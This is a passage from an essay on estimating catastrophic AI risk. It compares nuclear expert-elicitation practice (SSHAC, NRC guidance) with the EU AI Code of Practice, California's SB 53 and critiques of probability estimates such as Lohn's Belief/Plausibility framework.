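SSHAC separated two roles that experts tend to mix. A proponent argues for a particular model, often their own, while an evaluator has to weigh all the credible models, including those of rivals. One person can do both at different times, but everyone should know which role that person is in. Separating the roles makes advocacy visible and gives someone else the job of judging it, though it does not remove motivated reasoning.

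The committee also defined four levels of effort. At Level 1 a small team reviews the literature, and at Level 2 it also contacts individual experts. Level 3 adds workshops in which proponents defend their models. At Level 4 several evaluators each make their own assessment, and a facilitator combines the assessments.

NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) adapts these rules for other subjects and sets out ten steps, from defining the question to peer review. Experts must speak for themselves, not for their employers, and disclose conflicts of interest before the organisers choose the panel. Every expert receives all the data. Reviewers follow the work from the start, so they can object while there is still time to change it. The guidance also warns staff not to use judgement to fill gaps in a company's safety case when they could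 ask the company for more information.

The NRC's stated aim is to represent the "center, body, and range" of the technical community's views. This is a modest aim, because a whole community can be wrong. A panel that accurately represented forecasters' views of AI in 2022 would have reproduced their underestimate of progress. Cooke's performance weights are designed to correct for this, but the NRC has left guidance on weighting for future work.

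These procedures are expensive. Goossens and Cooke report that studies with their method used four to 20 experts and between one person-month and one person-year in total. Seismic studies at Levels 3 and 4 typically take years and cost millions of dollars. The NRC describes one panel, on a rare type of leak, that met online to save money.

Even careful panels remain very uncertain. In 1996 ten earth scientists estimated the annual chance that a volcano would break through the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Their average was about 1 in 70 million, and the upper end of their combined 90% range was roughly 90 times the lower end. Such a wide range need not be a failure, since the earlier complaint was that the stated ranges were too narrow.

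### What the AI rules ask for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most detailed requirements for estimating AI risk. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories promise to model each systemic risk from their most advanced models and to estimate its probability and severity. As Jackson and colleagues point out, the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. An estimate can be a number, a range or a word such as "moderate". The Code mentions expert panels only in a list of possible sources of information.

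California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is mainly a transparency law. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. They choose the method themselves. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment and say how much outsiders were involved in it.

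| | NRC guidance | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Advice to staff | Voluntary, but linked to binding law | Binding |
| Method | Ten-step elicitation | "State of the art", in numbers or words | Developer's choice |
| Independence | Experts disclose conflicts and do not represent employers | Outsiders test models, with exceptions; no rule on who estimates the risk | Developer describes its use of outsiders |
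| Recorded reasons | Data, models, process and limitations | Justification in a report to the EU's AI Office | Summary of the assessment and results |
| Publication | Documentation that users can follow | Summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Framework and summary, with redactions |

Neither set of AI rules requires developers to say who made an estimate, what question the estimators answered or how much they disagreed. Lewis and colleagues could criticise the control-rod figure because they could see how the team had calculated it, whereas an outsider who reads that a risk is "moderate" cannot check that rating in the same way.

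Developers usually build their own frameworks around capability thresholds. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set levels of risk they would consider intolerable, again without an agreed method for measuring those levels. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that published estimates were largely limited to what models can do, which is only one input to a risk estimate.

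Companies still rely on judgement under these frameworks. Anthropic, for example, relied on a survey of 16 employees to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. The NRC's principles could allow some company experts, because they call for freedom from conflicts only "to the extent practical", but a panel made up entirely of the developer's staff would fall far short of them.

AI rules can reasonably leave the choice of method to developers, because nobody has shown which procedure works best for AI and a detailed rule could lock in a bad one. This argument gives less support to keeping the procedure secret, because regulators could require developers to publish the questions and the anonymous answers without telling them how to combine the estimates.

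### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

Engineers design a reactor part by part, and they can test a valve thousands of times to learn how often it fails. Developers train an AI system instead of specifying how it works inside, so they don't understand it well enough to list its parts and how often each one fails. Touzet and colleagues expect this lack of understanding to persist as long as companies build AI this way.

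Reactor analysts also know which accident they fear most, whereas the possible harms from a general-purpose system are open-ended. This makes the mistake in the car experiment more likely. An expert shown five ways to misuse a model may give too little weight to unlisted ones. Jackson and colleagues describe one response, Wisakanto and colleagues' adaptation of nuclear risk assessment. Assessors work systematically through a system's capabilities, knowledge and possible effects, trace paths to harm in both directions, and give risk bands instead of exact probabilities. This should reduce omissions, but it cannot reveal a kind of harm that nobody has imagined.

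AI also changes faster. Lewis and colleagues criticised Rasmussen's team for studying two reactors and extending the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. Applying an estimate for last year's AI model to this year's has the same weakness, probably to a greater degree. A three-year earthquake study is still useful when it ends because the geology has hardly changed, but after a three-year study of an AI model, the model might already be obsolete.

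Finally, attackers differ from faulty equipment such as pumps because they look for the best moment to act and can change their methods when a defence improves, so past rates of success may stop applying. The Reactor Safety Study left sabotage out of its calculations, so its methods were not designed for the misuse of AI.

The contrast with AI rules is easy to exaggerate, however, because nuclear regulation is a better model for recording and checking judgements than for showing that the resulting numbers are right. In *Empires built on sand*, Downer and Ramana (2020) use the American approval of the AP1000 reactor to argue that reactor safety assessments are fundamentally implausible. Lewis and colleagues accepted that no fault tree can be complete, and doubted the study's claim that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

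### The case against asking for probabilities

Some critics object to asking for a probability at all. In a July 2024 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Forecasters can sometimes use the frequency of similar events, or a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. Neither exists for human extinction caused by AI, so forecasters have only personal judgement, and nobody can measure their skill at predicting such rare events. The essay also argued that governments should be able to justify costly restrictions to people who don't share a forecaster's intuitions.

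In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) objects that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Only one side in six definitely has a star, so your "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. All three hidden sides could also have stars, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides are like those you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

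For AI, Lohn would have experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Then:

Belief = C; Plausibility = 1 − N; probability = C / (C + N)

Lohn applies this to the Forecasting Research Institute's debate between people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it. The two groups could in principle have had the same Belief in catastrophe, even though their probabilities differed by a factor of 250.

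| Hypothetical answer | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Concerned participant | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.9% |

In this example, the 25% rests on almost no evidence. If the concerned participant found a little more evidence against a catastrophe, raising N from 0.0015 to 0.0045, the probability would fall to 10%. A policymaker would want to know that the figure could change so easily. Lohn therefore recommends keeping the probability question and adding two more, one on the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe and one on the strength of the evidence against it.

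The extra questions seem useful, but the method for combining the answers has serious problems. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If both assign the remainder to ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. It falls to about 3% or 4%, depending on the combination rule, if they are instead certain to that degree that no catastrophe will happen.

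The 32% figure also assumes that the experts have independent evidence. Under the same rule, ten experts who were each 15% certain and otherwise ignorant would have a combined Belief of 80% (1 − 0.85¹⁰). AI experts mostly read the same papers, so the rule would count the same evidence many times. Lohn offers a different rule for shared evidence, which gives a result close to an average. He acknowledges that having several rules, with sometimes paradoxical results, is an important shortcoming.

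Belief and Plausibility also depend on experts' judgement, so anchoring and overconfidence could distort them too. Lohn says they might be less accurate than probabilities, partly because analysts have had less practice with them, but his main aim is clearer communication. His approach resembles the Lewis group's preference for bounds, but the group added that bounds are useful only if they are not too wide. A range from 0.05% to 99.9% gives a regulator very little to act on.

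### Decisions without stated numbers

A decision about whether to adopt a safeguard relies on an assumed probability of harm, even if nobody states it. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and would halve the chance of an AI-enabled attack that does $100 billion in damage. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the chance of the attack is above 0.1% ($50 million divided by half of $100 billion). A company that decides against it is acting as if the chance were lower, or as if other people's losses mattered less than its own costs. If the company writes down its estimate, others can see which of these explains the decision.

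Regulators do not have to base every decision on probabilities. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine estimates of risk with fixed requirements for the worst events. A government could likewise ban some uses of AI without estimating how often they would cause a disaster. But it would still have to choose between safeguards for the uses it allowed, which involves judging how likely different harms are.

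A stated calculation is also easier to correct. Lewis and colleagues noted that the control-rod method caused the most uproar because it was so well defined mathematically, not because it mattered most. On vaguer questions, each side could only say that the other was wrong.

None of this helps when experts have no basis for giving a number. Goossens and Cooke suggest that a question suits expert judgement if researchers can measure something closely related. Experts can be asked how far a toxic cloud spreads 50 kilometres from a leak, which researchers cannot measure, because researchers can measure the spread at one kilometre. By that standard, how much AI helps an attacker with one step of a cyberattack is a suitable question, because trials can test similar tasks. The chance of human extinction by 2100 mostly is not, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much stronger there.

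Despite its faults, the Reactor Safety Study respected this distinction. Its experts judged individual steps in an accident, and none gave a subjective probability for a core melt as a whole. SaferAI's cybercrime panel worked similarly, whereas surveys about extinction ask AI researchers directly for its overall probability.
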